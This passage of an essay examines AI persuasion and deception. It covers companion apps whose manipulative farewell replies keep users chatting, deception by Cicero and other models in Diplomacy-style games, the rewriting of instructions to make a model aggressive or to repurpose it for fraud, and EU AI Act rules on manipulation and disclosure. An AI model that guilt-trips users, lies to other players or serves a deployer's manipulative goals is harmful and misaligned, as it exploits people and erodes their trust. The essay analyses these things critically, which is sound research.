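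The researchers then tested the tactics in controlled chats, as part of a series of experiments with 3,300 American adults. People were up to 14 times as active after saying goodbye when they got a manipulative reply instead of a neutral one. That is the strongest result, and it may amount to only a few extra messages, since people normally do very little after saying goodbye. Still, the comparison with neutral replies shows that the wording caused people to stay.

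People stayed out of curiosity and anger at being pressured, rather than enjoyment. Some of the angry users may have stayed to object. The app did not need feelings of its own to keep them talking. The tactics also had a downside for the companies, because participants recognised the manipulation and became more inclined to give up the app and speak badly of it, especially when the reply was needy or coercive.

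These results are in some tension with the finding that facts persuade better than feelings, but the two studies measured different things. Keeping someone in a chat for another minute only requires a reaction, not the reasons needed to change their view of a policy. De Freitas and colleagues also measured immediate behaviour, so their results provide little evidence about whether emotional appeals could change a person's beliefs or persuade them to hand over their savings.

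### Missing guilt and missing spite

If guilt keeps people from cheating, as Frank argued, a persuader that feels nothing lacks an important restraint. *Artificial Influence* (2023) adds that AI systems don't tire and don't have reputations to protect in the way people do. They can also draft many replies and pick the most persuasive, which is a stronger version of what Cicero's value filter did.

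The persuasion experiments suggest that the AI's advantage did not come from being tireless or free of guilt. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, which also reduced how much it said, it only tied with the coached debaters, even though it was still tireless and felt no guilt. Some models also made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. If the absence of guilt led directly to dishonesty, all the models should have been less accurate than people.

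The experiments were a weak test of guilt, however, because arguing for a policy gives an honest person little to feel guilty about. Guilt probably matters more before a conversation starts. A gang that wants to defraud thousands of pensioners has to recruit people to talk to them, and some of the people it approaches will refuse, quit or go to the police. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a shortage of human workers has limited both fraud and influence campaigns. A program removes that limit unless its developer has trained it to refuse such work.

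Stamina could also matter more over months than it did over 14 minutes. None of these experiments tested a slow fraud in which a system writes to someone every day until they trust it.

Cicero only partly supports the opposite view, that a machine without feelings should be safer because it has no spite or ambition of its own. Its planner placed no value on revenge, but in DeepMind's sanctioning programs, one term in a formula had much the same effect as spite. Language models have also learned from text by spiteful and ambitious people. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Qwen3's messages became more aggressive as the game went on, and the other players had to deal with that regardless of what was happening inside the model.

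A program's lack of ambition also doesn't help much if its owner is ambitious. The companion apps mostly earn money from subscriptions, extra purchases or advertising, so their companies gain when users stay longer. Replies like "Please don't leave" serve that interest whether or not the app has any desire for the user to stay.

This leads to a third position, supported by considerable evidence, that the danger lies in the goal and in whoever deploys the system. In *When Agents Lie*, the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. In the simulation described above, false declarations became more common when lying was allowed. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, researchers rewrote Devstral-Small's instructions to encourage attacks, telling it that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". It then won nine games out of ten as France,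 up from three. A fraudster could similarly repurpose a charity's fundraising program by changing a few sentences of its instructions.

Developers share responsibility with the people who deploy a system, because developers' choices affect what it will do when nobody has told it to deceive or to be honest. In *Four Bridges*, models in the same situation ranged from almost never deceiving to always doing so, a difference that must come from how their developers made them. In the simulation, many declarations were false even without permission to lie. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that if rival campaigns all depend on the same few models, the companies that supply them can decide which positions the models will argue for.

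The models in *Four Bridges* behaved very differently from one another, which is a problem for both of the other views. Nobody has shown that any of these models feels guilt or spite, so the absence of those feelings cannot explain the differences.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules on manipulation and disclosure. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities related to people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

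The ban covers distortion that is either the objective or the effect of a technique, so a regulator need not prove that anyone planned the result. This avoids some of the argument about whether Cicero intended to deceive, but the word "purposefully" partly reopens the question of intent. If a companion app had learned its needy farewells by imitating people, as Cicero learned its excuses, its maker could claim that nobody had chosen them. That defence would be weaker once the company knew about the farewells and kept them because they worked.

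The requirement of significant harm is a larger obstacle. A program that persuades someone to hand over their savings would clearly meet it. A guilt-inducing reply that keeps someone chatting a few minutes longer probably would not, unless it happened often enough to do real damage. A stream of policy arguments, some of them false, would also be hard to bring under the ban, since each conversation has a small effect and political persuasion is normally legal.

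Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact with people to design them so that users are told they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. A commercial version of Cicero that joined a league of human players without disclosing that it was an AI would break this rule. Meta's experiment might be exempt even if it were run today, because the Act does not cover systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

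Later games with forewarned players suggest that disclosing that Cicero was an AI would have made a difference. Disclosure may do much less against persuasion by argument. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Companion apps also direct their appeals at users who already know they are talking to a program.
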